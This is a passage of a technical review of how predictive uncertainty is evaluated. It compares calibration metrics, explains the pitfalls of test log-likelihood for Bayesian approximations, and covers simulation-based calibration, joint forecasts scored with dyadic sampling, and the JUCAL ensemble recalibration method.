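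Some of this disagreement is expected, because RMSE and CRPS partly measure how hard a dataset is, while a model can be well calibrated on a hard dataset and badly calibrated on an easy one. The second comparison avoids this problem by using the same model before and after recalibration. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to the models for the real datasets and counted only changes of more than 3% in a measure. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse, so researchers could pick whichever measure suited them.

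Those results can't show which measure is right, because nobody knows the true uncertainty in real data. For their last test, they therefore simulated predictions with known, correct uncertainties and then deliberately spoiled them in four ways:

- They shrank every stated standard deviation by 10%.
- They multiplied the standard deviations by factors from 0.9 to 1.1.
- They multiplied every predicted mean by 0.9.
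- They multiplied the means by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the standard deviations by factors from 1.1 to 0.9.

The coverage and quantile measures almost always detected the first fault, while NLL and CRPS generally did not. Much of this difference comes from the 3% threshold, because a percentage threshold is easier to exceed for measures whose best value is zero. If errors are Gaussian and σ is 10% too small, CRPS rises by only 0.3%, whereas ENCE rises from near zero to 0.11. Percentage changes in NLL also mean little, because recording a length in centimetres instead of metres adds log 100, or 4.6, to every model's NLL.

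In the third test, CRPS and some other scores often improved. Wibbeke and colleagues count this as a mistake, but the predictions may have become more accurate. Each prediction was the true outcome y plus noise with variance σ², and multiplying it by 0.9 also shrinks the noise. The mean squared error changes from σ² to 0.81σ² + 0.01y², which is lower whenever y is within about 4.4σ of zero.

The fourth fault is the most realistic, and Wibbeke and colleagues repeated this test 100 times. ENCE detected the fault in most datasets, as did a similar measure based on variances and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC). Among the proper scores, only NLL did so reliably. The quantile measures wrongly showed an improvement on about half the datasets. Detection was worst on the two smallest datasets, which had 164 and 206 cases. Wibbeke and colleagues advise using at least 500 to 1,000.

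CWC was the most stable measure of all. It is the average interval width, divided by the range of outcomes, and multiplied by

1 + exp(−η × (coverage − target))

if coverage is below the target. With the usual η of 50 and a target of 95%, coverage of 94.9% roughly doubles the score compared with 95%. This sudden jump makes it easy to exceed a 3% threshold, but also means that a handful of outcomes can decide the result. Wibbeke and colleagues prefer ENCE because it doesn't need a penalty setting like η and isn't tied to one coverage level.

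Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*. They compared four measures, not including ENCE, and preferred the quantile-based calibration error, which Levi and colleagues had criticised. The other three were NLL, the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error, and the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE). To compute AUSE, one removes the most uncertain cases first and tracks the average error of the rest, then compares this with removing the cases with the largest errors first. AUSE measures how well the stated uncertainty ranks the errors (lower is better), much as AUROC measures how well a classifier's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

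The measures were compared on four synthetic datasets, mainly for stability and ease of interpretation. Calibration error needed the fewest test cases to settle at its long-run value, and it has a clear best value of zero. But it sometimes gave a different ranking of models from the other measures. On a dataset with a gap in the training data, an ensemble had a better calibration error than a second type of model (0.015 against 0.030) but a worse NLL (36.4 against 31.2). On another dataset, where each input had two likely outcomes, the ensemble predicted their average. Its AUSE was nearly perfect at 0.007, but calibration error and NLL both showed the poor fit.

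Their test on real images shows that a lower calibration error doesn't always mean a better model. They added increasing noise to pairs of images from which a network estimated disparity, the shift of each point between the left and right view. The average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, but calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.17. This may be because the network had been underconfident and its errors grew to match its predicted uncertainty.

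The two studies recommend different measures largely because they addressed different questions. Calibration error is more stable on small test sets, but it can miss faults that cancel each other out, as in Wibbeke and colleagues' fourth test. ENCE is therefore the safer choice for checking predicted variances when there are a thousand or more test cases. It still needs to be paired with AUSE or the coefficient of variation to detect a constant σ, and with RMSE to detect a network that has stopped learning its hard cases.

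## Bayesian approximations chosen by test log-likelihood

Each network in the previous section had one fixed set of weights. Bayesian statisticians also put a probability distribution on the parameters, such as a network's weights or the slope of a line. They start with a prior, which describes the parameters before anyone sees the data. They then use Bayes' rule to multiply the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each parameter value, and rescale the product to get the posterior, the updated distribution. To predict a new outcome, they average the predictions of all parameter values, weighted by the posterior. This average is called the posterior predictive distribution.

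For most models, researchers cannot compute the posterior exactly, so they use approximate inference algorithms, which produce either a simpler distribution near the posterior or samples from roughly the right distribution. They often judge the approximation by the test log-likelihood of its predictions, where higher is better. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) cites 16 papers that compare approximations this way. More recently, *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2026) reports test negative log-likelihood for a Bayesian neural network because there are no exact posterior samples to compare with.

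### A slope lost to a better score

Deshpande and colleagues use linear regression to show how choosing an approximation by test log-likelihood can go wrong. They simulated 100 points with a true slope of 1 and noise that grows with the input x, and fitted a line whose noise variance was fixed at 1. This model is misspecified, meaning that no values of its parameters reproduce the process that generated the data. The exact posterior gives a 95% interval for the slope of [0.63, 1.07], which excludes zero, so an analyst would conclude that x and the outcome are related.

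Next they computed a variational approximation, the closest match to the posterior among round Gaussians. It was almost identical to the exact posterior. They then multiplied its variance by factors of up to 30 and scored each version on 10,000 new points. Test log-likelihood improved as the approximation widened. The best-scoring version gives an interval of [−0.29, 1.99], which includes zero, so an analyst who chose it would no longer conclude that there is a relationship.

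This happens because the model assumes a noise variance of 1, while the true noise variance averages about 1.81. Uncertainty about the line adds about 0.02 to the predicted variance under the exact posterior and about 0.68 under the widest approximation. The widest approximation therefore predicts a total variance of 1.68 on average, which is much closer to the truth, but only because uncertainty about the slope makes up for noise that the model left out.

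Tuning can unintentionally have the same effect as deliberately inflating a variance thirtyfold. In a second experiment, Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 500 points from the curve x² − 2x − 1 and approximated the posterior with SWAG, a popular method for neural networks. SWAG runs an optimiser with steps large enough to keep it moving around the best solution, and fits a Gaussian to the solutions it visits. The learning rate sets the step size and therefore affects how wide the approximation is, and users have to choose this rate by rule of thumb.

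Of five SWAG learning rates between 0.001 and 10, the largest gave the best test log-likelihood but the worst approximation to the exact posterior. Its interval for the slope is [−4.46, 0.74], while the exact interval is [−1.96, −1.79]. The model again assumed too little noise, with a variance of 0.5 when the points scatter around the best line with a variance of 2.5. Because the test set had 10,000 fresh points, the problem is that test log-likelihood is a poor proxy for approximation quality here, not statistical overfitting.

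### Distance to the data source, not to the posterior

Expected test log-likelihood equals

constant − KL(true source of the data ‖ approximate predictive distribution),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the constant is the same for every approximation. The exact posterior does not appear in this formula. Ranking approximations by the score therefore makes sense only if the exact posterior predictive distribution is close to the true source.

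A simpler invented case shows how far apart the two goals can be. Suppose someone estimates a mean from 100 measurements, assuming a noise variance of 1 when it is really 4. With a flat prior, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its 95% interval is ±0.20. An approximation with the same centre and variance s² predicts new measurements with variance 1 + s². If the centre is about right, test log-likelihood is highest at s² = 3, which gives an interval of ±3.4. The exact posterior is too narrow, since the average of 100 such measurements has a standard deviation of 0.2, or an interval of ±0.39. Some widening would therefore be an improvement, but the best-scoring interval is almost nine times as wide as the ±0.39 interval.

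The discrepancy can persist even when the model is correct. Deshpande and colleagues drew ten points from a line with slope −2 and intercept −1, and fitted a model with the correct form and noise. Approximations with four and five times the variance of the best round Gaussian scored better than the exact posterior, by more than sampling error, though even wider ones eventually scored worse. With so few points, the exact posterior is centred some distance from the true values, and a moderately wider distribution puts more probability near them.

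This example is rather unfavorable to the exact posterior. Under the prior, the slope and intercept are likely to be similar, with a correlation of 0.9, and only about 2.5% of draws are as unusual as −2 and −1. If the parameters came from the prior, the exact posterior would have the best expected score over many datasets, because log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, but an analyst with a single dataset can't rely on that average.

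In some fields, the exact posterior is the true distribution of an outcome that researchers can observe. *Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps* (2026) compares decoders for quantum error correction, which estimate the probability of a logical outcome from the pattern of detected errors. Here, the difference in expected log-loss between two decoders equals the difference in their average KL divergence from the exact posterior, so the researchers could rank decoders on codes too large for anyone to compute the posterior. This equality does not hold for regression slopes and network weights, which nobody observes.

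A reviewer suggested to Deshpande and colleagues that the problem should disappear with enough data and a correct model. The posterior then concentrates around the true parameter, its predictions approach the distribution that generated the data, and the score measures distance from the exact predictive distribution. They accept the argument but reply that practically every real model is misspecified, and that someone certain of the parameters has little reason to compute a posterior.

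Even then, the score would be insensitive to large errors in the posterior's width. Suppose the noise variance in the measurement example is 1, the estimated mean is exactly right, and an approximation doubles the posterior's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2. The expected test log-likelihood falls by only 0.00035, and it would take about 13,000 test cases for that gap to exceed two standard errors.

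Some papers use a variant of test log-likelihood that favours too little uncertainty. *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* and *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (2026) compute the test NLL of each sampled set of weights separately and then average the results, instead of scoring the averaged prediction. An approximation gets the lowest average by putting all its probability on the single set of weights with the lowest test loss, which leaves it with no epistemic uncertainty.

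### Neural networks with too little uncertainty

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, found that the ordinary score can also be better when a method's uncertainty is too low. They trained small networks on 80 points from the curve 0.1x³, with none between −1 and 1, and tested them across the whole range. As a reference for ten methods that need less computation, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that converges to the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Four of the ten are in the table. Probabilistic backpropagation fits a simple distribution to the weights, the ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, and SGLD and SGHMC are samplers that save time by using small batches of data.

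| Method | Test log-likelihood | Average width of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| HMC (reference) | −0.42 | 3.09 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | −0.25 | 2.01 |
| Ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 |
| SGLD | −0.28 | 2.06 |
| SGHMC | −0.53 | 3.71 |

Probabilistic backpropagation had the best test log-likelihood of the ten methods. Its intervals are barely wider than the 1.96 that noise alone accounts for, so they include hardly any uncertainty about the curve, even in the gap where it had no data. The reference posterior is wide there because the prior allows much wigglier curves than the real one. Yao and colleagues judged SGHMC's predictions the most similar to the reference, but SGHMC had the worst test log-likelihood. Coverage could not distinguish the methods, since every method's intervals contained all the test outcomes.

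These scores are too good for noisy test data. With a noise variance of 0.25, even someone who knew the true curve would average a log-likelihood of about −0.73. The researchers therefore seem to have tested on the noiseless curve, which makes narrow intervals score better than they would on noisy data. The top method would probably still beat the reference on noisy outcomes, because its mean predictions were accurate.

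On a second dataset, whose variation matched the prior, the scores were more informative. HMC scored −1.40 and SGHMC −1.27, a difference within the variation between runs. Probabilistic backpropagation scored −107, and its 95% intervals covered only 32% of outcomes, compared with 86% for HMC. Yao and colleagues conclude that predictive scores don't distinguish bad models from bad inference, and recommend comparing inference methods on synthetic data where the reference posterior is known to predict well.

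### Comparing with a reference posterior

*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) repeats the warning from Deshpande and colleagues and uses test log-likelihood together with other predictive and calibration measures. This is better than relying on one score, but the other measures also compare predictions with outcomes, so they can miss the same fault.

The most direct check, where possible, is to compute the approximation's distance to the exact posterior. Deshpande and colleagues used the 2-Wasserstein distance, which bounds how much the means and variances of two distributions can differ. It detected all the inflated approximations, as did the KL divergence in the two cases where they checked it.

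*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) measures the KL divergence for a small Bayesian network through an identity:

KL(approximation ‖ exact posterior) = log marginal likelihood − ELBO.

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over the prior, and the ELBO is the quantity that variational methods maximise. The marginal likelihood is usually too hard to compute, but the researchers could estimate it by random sampling because they simulated their data from the prior. Exact or nearly exact comparisons like these are possible only for small or specially chosen problems, and an approximation that does well on these may do badly on a harder posterior.

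*Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) proposes a check that needs no reference posterior. The check draws samples from the approximation and weights each one by the posterior density divided by the approximate density. If a few weights dominate, the approximation is poor.

For large networks, the usual reference is long-run sampling. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on 512 TPU chips for a 20-layer image classifier. On CIFAR-10, this took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. They then measured how far the predictions of methods that need less computation were from the HMC predictions. Their measure was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities, averaged over images. The table gives results for the ordinary test images and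 for versions with corruptions such as blur and noise. The HMC row compares one run, or chain, with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Total variation, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| SGHMC, cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 0.194 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 0.214 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 0.220 |
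| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 0.245 |

On ordinary images, the more accurate methods were also closer to the HMC reference. On corrupted images, HMC was the least accurate method. SGLD was the most accurate, but SGHMC was closer to HMC, so choosing the most accurate method would not have given the closest approximation.

Long-run sampling takes a lot of compute, and even then nobody can prove that the sampler has found all the important regions of a posterior. Izmailov and colleagues ran a standard test that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. By this test, the chains agreed well on 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but some individual weights clearly differed between chains.

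Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) re-examined the same chains in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* The three chains all predicted the same class for 90% of ordinary test images, but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. Resampled versions of a single chain agreed on more than 94% of images in every case, so the disagreement between chains doesn't come from having too few samples. Each chain had apparently explored only part of the posterior. Distances to this reference on corrupted images are therefore less trustworthy than they appear in the table.

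### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration tests an inference algorithm without any reference posterior. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with that value.
3. Run the algorithm on the dataset and draw, say, 100 samples from its posterior.
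4. Count how many samples are below the value from step 1.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the counts.

If the algorithm is correct, the drawn value and the samples come from the same distribution, so every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely and the histogram is flat. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide, peaks at both ends mean they are too narrow, and a slope means they are biased.

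The widest approximation in the 100-point regression would clearly fail the test. Its interval is about 5.2 times as wide as the exact one, so in 95% of repetitions the count would be between roughly 35 and 65. The test uses data simulated from the model, so it isn't affected by the model being wrong about the real data, but it also can't reveal a wrong model.

Talts and colleagues used 10,000 simulated datasets to test an automatic variational method on plain linear regression and found that it badly misestimated the slope. Their examples took at most a few hours on computing clusters. Thousands of repetitions are not feasible for a network that needs 60 million epochs to produce one posterior.

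The test also misses some errors. An algorithm that ignores the data and returns the prior passes, because the drawn value and the samples both come from the prior. Such an algorithm is the Bayesian counterpart of forecaster A, who always said 0.5 and was perfectly calibrated. An algorithm can also pass if it gets the distribution of each parameter right but the correlations between parameters wrong.

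Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) solve much of this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* by ranking quantities that depend on the data as well as the parameters. A good default is the likelihood of the simulated dataset, computed for the drawn parameter value and for each sample. In their tests, ranking this likelihood took only a handful of simulations to expose an algorithm that returned the prior, and about 20 to expose one that ignored one of three data points. When the algorithm ignored one point in 20, the signal was still weak after 1,000 simulations.

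Faults can also cancel out when averaged over the prior, or affect only a rare kind of dataset. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, therefore test the algorithm near the analyst's actual data. They draw parameters from the fitted posterior, simulate extra data, and refit the model to the real and simulated data together. They tried this on a model of 50 groups, written in two mathematically equivalent ways. With the original test, they found no fault in either version after 500 repetitions. With the new test, they found clear miscalibration in one version on one dataset and in the other version on a second dataset.

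The new test draws its parameters from the approximation it is checking. Säilynoja and colleagues argue plausibly, but do not prove, that a faulty algorithm is very unlikely to remain consistent with itself when more data arrive.

### When prediction is the goal

Many people use Bayesian methods only to get good predictions. Deshpande and colleagues defend test log-likelihood for this purpose because it estimates how close the predictions are to the distribution that generated the data. It is also essentially the only strictly proper score that depends solely on the density at the outcome. In their first example, the widest approximation predicts new outcomes better than the exact posterior. Sharma and colleagues go further and question whether the full posterior is worth pursuing. On CIFAR-100, a network with random weights only in its last block and output layer had a lower test NLL (0.834)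 than one with all weights random (0.944). NLL is suitable evidence here because their claim is about prediction.

But predictions have several qualities too, and a single score can balance them poorly. As with networks trained on Gaussian NLL, a model with a better log-likelihood can make less accurate point predictions. Deshpande and colleagues give two examples.

The first example compares two Gaussian processes, which are flexible Bayesian models of curves, fitted to 100 noisy points from a sine wave. One followed the wave well, with an RMSE of 0.355, but its noise variance was fixed at 1.6 when the true value was 0.1. The other predicted a nearly flat line, with an RMSE of 0.737, and treated the wave as noise, yet it had the better test log-likelihood. If someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix by rescaling each model's variance to match its actual errors, which would put the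 first model ahead by about log(0.737/0.355) = 0.73.

In the second example, the true line is y = x and the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. One model has the correct line but Gaussian noise, and the other has Laplace noise but an intercept fixed at 0.45 instead of 0. Both were fitted by maximum likelihood to 100,000 points, so a lack of data doesn't explain their errors.

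| Model | Test log-likelihood | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Right line, wrong noise | −1.420 | 1.000 |
| Wrong line, right noise | −1.389 | 1.025 |

A model with both parts right would score −1.347, so the wrong noise lowers the score by 0.073 and the wrong line lowers it by 0.042. Only the wrong line affects RMSE. Deshpande and colleagues advise choosing a score whose divergence measures the quantity of interest, such as squared error for a mean. If both the mean and the variance matter, they suggest the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only those two numbers from the forecast.

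## Predictions that are right one at a time and wrong together

The test log-likelihoods in the previous section were averages over marginal forecasts, each of which concerns one input and one outcome. A joint forecast gives a probability to every combination of several outcomes. A model can give the right probabilities for each outcome separately and the wrong probabilities for their combinations.

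Suppose one coin is fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal chance. For a single toss of either coin, the right forecast is a 0.5 chance of heads. Over n tosses, the second coin can produce only two sequences, all heads or all tails, so the right joint forecast gives each a probability of 1/2. The joint log loss is minus the log of the probability given to the whole sequence. For this forecast it is ln 2, or about 0.693, for any n. Someone who treats the second coin as fair gives every sequence a probability of 1/2ⁿ and has a loss of n ln 2, or about 6.93 for ten tosses.

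The difference arises because only the right forecast uses the results of earlier tosses. Joint log loss is the sum of the losses on each toss, given the tosses before it. The first toss reveals which kind of coin it is, so the right forecast has a loss of 0.693 on that toss and zero afterwards, while the fair-coin forecast has a loss of 0.693 on every toss.

Single-input scores cannot detect this. If a test set contains 1,000 coins of the second kind, each tossed once, about half come up heads. Forecasting 0.5 for all of them gives the same NLL, Brier score and ECE as it would for 1,000 fair coins. As in the previous section, the expected log loss is a constant, the entropy of the true distribution, plus the KL divergence between that distribution and the forecast. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats the entropy as noise and the KL divergence as the epistemic part. For the fair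 coin, the entropy is 0.693 and the KL divergence is 0. For the other coin, the values are reversed, because its outcome is already fixed and only knowledge is missing. More data would remove the epistemic part but not the noise.

An ordinary neural network treats every coin as fair in this sense, because its only joint forecast is the product of its single forecasts. An ensemble can do better if we multiply the probabilities each member gives to the labels in the batch, then average these products over the members. If half the members give heads a probability of 1 and the other half give tails a probability of 1, the average is the right joint forecast for the second coin.

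### The Neural Testbed

In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues measured how well common methods make joint forecasts. They generated classification problems with two input numbers and two classes, using a random neural network to set the true probability of each class. Each problem had one of three noise levels and between 1 and 1,000 training cases. Because the true probabilities were known, they could score forecasts by their KL divergence from those probabilities.

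The table compares seven methods. Bayes by backprop fits a Gaussian to each weight, and a hypermodel generates a network's weights from random numbers. Prior functions are fixed random networks, one added to each ensemble member. The Langevin sampler is a version of SGLD from the previous section.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | KL, one input | KL, ten inputs jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
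| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampler | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

On single inputs, no method was significantly better than the single network. On ten inputs together, the ensemble with prior functions had a KL divergence 26% lower than the single network's, and the Langevin sampler's was 31% lower, though the sampler needed orders of magnitude more computation. The plain ensemble and dropout, two of the most popular methods, were barely better than the single network. ECE ranked the single network first and the ensemble with prior functions last.

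Osband and colleagues chose each method's settings by the single-input score plus a tenth of the joint score. The plain ensemble did poorly on joint forecasts even though its settings were chosen partly by joint score. When the researchers changed the network that generated the problems, the ranking by joint score stayed much the same, while rankings by single-input score sometimes reversed.

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, explain what prior functions add to an ensemble. In linear regression, all members of a plain ensemble minimise the same loss, which has a single minimum, so they end up identical and express no epistemic uncertainty. Neural networks that start from different random weights end up different, but nothing ensures that their differences reflect the right amount of uncertainty. A prior function pulls each member towards a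 different answer, except where there is enough training data to override it. Adding random noise to each member's training labels helps further when labels are much noisier for some inputs than for others. In linear regression, a very large ensemble with prior functions and added label noise reproduces the exact posterior if its settings are right.

### Two theorems about decisions

Suppose someone can bet that two tosses of the second coin will match, or that they will differ. The bet on a match always wins. A forecaster who treats the coin as fair has the best possible forecast for each toss but gives both bets a 50% chance, and so can only choose between them at random.

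Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, prove two general results of this kind:

- There is a decision problem, and a model with a small expected log loss on single inputs, for which the model's decisions are no better than random guesses.
- For any decision problem, a model with a small enough expected joint log loss leads to decisions with nearly the best expected reward.

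The second result holds for rewards between 0 and 1 that depend on the action and a set of labels. If the joint forecast for those labels has a KL divergence of d from the exact one, Pinsker's inequality limits the loss in expected reward to √(2d), so a divergence of 0.005 means a loss of at most 0.1. The score must cover all the labels that matter to the decision, because a good score on ten labels doesn't guarantee a small loss when the decision depends on a thousand.

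*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that joint forecasts matter in several classes of problem, including bandits, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The Neural Testbed study tested this on a bandit problem with 1,000 options and 50,000 choices. A method's joint score correlated strongly with the reward it missed, but its single-input score did not correlate significantly with that loss.

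Choosing which cases to label next also depends on knowing which uncertainty more data would resolve. In *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that it is often hard to keep a model's uncertainty estimates accurate as new labels arrive, so a model with a good joint score at the start may not keep it.

### The objection to random batches

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, considered joint log-likelihood for regression models but rejected it after finding that the scores depended almost entirely on the single-input forecasts. This happens partly because randomly chosen inputs are usually far apart, so their outcomes are nearly uncorrelated.

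For two Gaussian outcomes with correlation ρ, ignoring the correlation raises the expected joint loss by −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.005 for ρ = 0.1 and 0.83 for ρ = 0.9. Stating twice the true standard deviation for both outcomes raises the loss by 0.64. In a random batch with weak correlations, small faults in the single forecasts therefore raise the joint loss much more than large faults in the correlations do.

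Wang and colleagues proposed three other measures:

- **Metacorrelation** is the correlation between the model's estimated correlations and the true ones. It requires synthetic data, since nobody knows the true values for real data.
- **Transductive active learning** lets the model choose which cases to label in order to improve predictions at known test inputs. It is closer to practical use but requires repeated retraining. On synthetic data, its results had a correlation of 0.76 with metacorrelation.
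- **Cross-normalised log-likelihood** replaces every model's means and variances with those of a reference model, so that only the correlations differ. It uses batches of five inputs that the reference model considers strongly correlated.

They used the last measure to rank seven methods on eight real datasets, from 0 for the best to 6 for the worst. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the best average rank, 1.82. Dropout had the worst, 4.73, although it did well on single-input likelihood. Plain ensembles came second with 1.91, much better than they did in the Neural Testbed. The two studies used different tasks and data, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on one joint measure either.

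### Dyadic sampling

The Neural Testbed avoided the objection partly because its inputs had only two dimensions, so ten random points often lay close together. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022), showed that random batches do fail when there are many possible inputs.

Their example is a bag of M coins, each with an unknown chance of heads, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who treats all tosses as independent and fair makes a mistake only if the same coin is drawn more than once. With ten random draws from 1,000 coins, the mistake adds only about 0.003 to the expected joint loss, out of a total of 6.93.

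Dyadic sampling guarantees repeats because the tester picks two inputs at random and fills a batch of ten by drawing only from those two. If each coin is drawn five times, the same forecaster's loss is about 0.74 higher than the ideal forecaster's, a gap nearly 300 times as large as before.

Testing on batches that repeat a single input would not catch every error in joint predictions. A forecaster who wrongly believes that all coins share the same unknown bias would get a perfect score on batches from one coin. With two coins, this forecaster treats heads on one as evidence about the other and gets a worse score.

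Scoring predictions on pairs of inputs can still miss dependence among three. Suppose three coins each have two heads or two tails, and the third has two heads exactly when the first two are alike. Any two are independent, so a forecaster who treats all three as independent gets a perfect dyadic score. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that such failures are possible but show that scoring pairs is enough for Gaussian processes under suitable conditions.

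In logistic regression with five or more input dimensions, dyadic batches of ten inputs clearly separated the ideal forecaster from one that always predicted 0.5, but even batches of 10,000 random inputs did not. On a version of the Neural Testbed with 100 input dimensions, dyadic sampling also separated the methods, in much the same order as in two dimensions, while random batches gave practically the same results as single inputs.

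The researchers then tested the seven methods on ten real datasets, including CIFAR-10. Again, no method predicted single inputs significantly better than a single network did, but the dyadic scores differed widely and had a correlation of 0.94 with those on synthetic data. An epinet is a small network that adds epistemic uncertainty to an existing network. Adding one to a ResNet on ImageNet gave it a better dyadic score than an ensemble of 100 networks and hardly changed its single-image log loss.

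The real-data results have a weakness. These datasets normally have one label per image, so an image sampled five times has the same label each time. Suppose half of all people would call a picture a rabbit and the other half a duck, but the dataset records only "rabbit". The correct forecast treats people's answers as independent and loses 5 × 0.693 = 3.47 on the five copies. A forecast that assumes everyone would give the same answer, with rabbit and duck equally likely, loses only 0.693. The score therefore rewards models for treating real noise as epistemic uncertainty. The synthetic problems avoid this because the tester can draw a fresh label each time.

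### Why minimising a loss does not teach honest doubt

Some methods train a single network to output a distribution over probabilities. For a coin flip, most of this distribution might lie between a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance of heads. Its width is meant to express epistemic uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) show in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the usual training losses do not make the width an accurate measure of that uncertainty.

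One common loss averages an ordinary score over the predicted distribution. For the Brier score of a yes-or-no outcome y, this average is

(y − m)² + v,

where m is the mean of the distribution and v its variance. The variance only adds to the loss. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the best report is therefore exactly 0.7 with complete certainty, the same as after 7 million heads in 10 million tosses. Bengs and colleagues prove that this happens with any convex loss, including NLL.

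Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a flat distribution, multiplied by a constant λ. Bengs and colleagues require, at minimum, that uncertainty fall on average as data accumulate and that it vanish with unlimited data. They prove that the first requirement fails if λ is too small and the second fails if λ is too large. The proofs don't rule out that some values in between might meet both.

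Their simulations show why a suitable λ would be hard to find. They measured the distribution's width by its entropy over 1,000 bins, where 0 means complete certainty and 9.97 means a flat distribution. The table gives averages after 10,000 tosses. The last row, which is not from their study, gives the approximate entropy of an ordinary Bayesian posterior with a flat prior.

| λ | Fair coin | Coin with a 5% chance of heads |
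|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.44 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 4.37 | 4.36 |
| 10 | 6.53 | 6.36 |
| Bayesian posterior | 4.37 | 3.17 |

With λ = 0.5, the width is right for the fair coin but too large for the biased one. With λ = 0.1, it is about right for the biased coin but too small for the fair one. The right λ depends on the probability the network is supposed to learn.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends the definition of a proper score to these distributions over probabilities. The two coins from the start of this section show that no such score can be strictly proper if it uses only one label per input. Under a strictly proper score, "certainly fair" would have the better expected score for the fair coin, and "two heads or two tails" would have it for the other. But a single toss has the same distribution for both coins, so whichever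 report has the better expected score for one coin also has it for the other.

Several independent labels for the same input remove this obstacle, as the joint log loss of the coins shows. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) uses such labels to guarantee that a model's estimate of noise matches the true average noise among inputs with the same prediction. A few labels per input can give a useful estimate, but the data required grows with the number of classes raised to the power of the number of labels. Ten classes and three labels per input give a factor of 1,000. Crowdsourcing can supply repeated labels, but not for events that happen only once, such as a patient's medical outcome.

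### JUCAL: two constants chosen by NLL

Temperature scaling makes an ensemble's averaged forecast more or less confident everywhere, regardless of whether the uncertainty comes from noise or from disagreement among the ensemble's members. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the two separately. It compares uncertainty from noise to doctors who are all unsure of a diagnosis, and uncertainty from disagreement to doctors who confidently contradict each other.

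If f is one member's logits and f̄ is the average over all members, JUCAL replaces f with

(f̄ + c₂(f − f̄)) / c₁.

The constant c₁ works like a temperature, and c₂ widens or narrows the disagreement between ensemble members. JUCAL then converts each member's logits to probabilities and averages them. It chooses both constants to minimise the NLL of this average on held-out data.

On 12 text-classification datasets, JUCAL lowered test NLL by up to 15% compared with existing methods. It also reduced by up to 20% the number of labels needed to include the right one with high confidence. Five models with JUCAL beat 50 temperature-scaled models on most datasets and measures.

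NLL can help choose c₂ because c₂ has the most effect on inputs where members disagree, and those inputs may need a different correction from the rest. But NLL depends only on the averaged forecast. Suppose two members have opposite logits for a yes-or-no question. Their average probability is 0.5 for every value of c₂, whether both predict 0.5 or one predicts "yes" with certainty and the other "no". NLL on this input therefore can't show whether the members should be unsure or should confidently disagree.

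None of the six measures in the main results scores joint forecasts. The best evidence for JUCAL's split between epistemic uncertainty and noise comes from training the 50-model ensembles on ten times as much data. Their estimated epistemic uncertainty fell on all six text collections, while the estimated noise did not fall consistently. These results are in the right direction, but they do not show that the estimated amounts are right. Scoring JUCAL on joint forecasts with repeated labels would test the amounts more directly.

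### Joint distributions of inputs and labels

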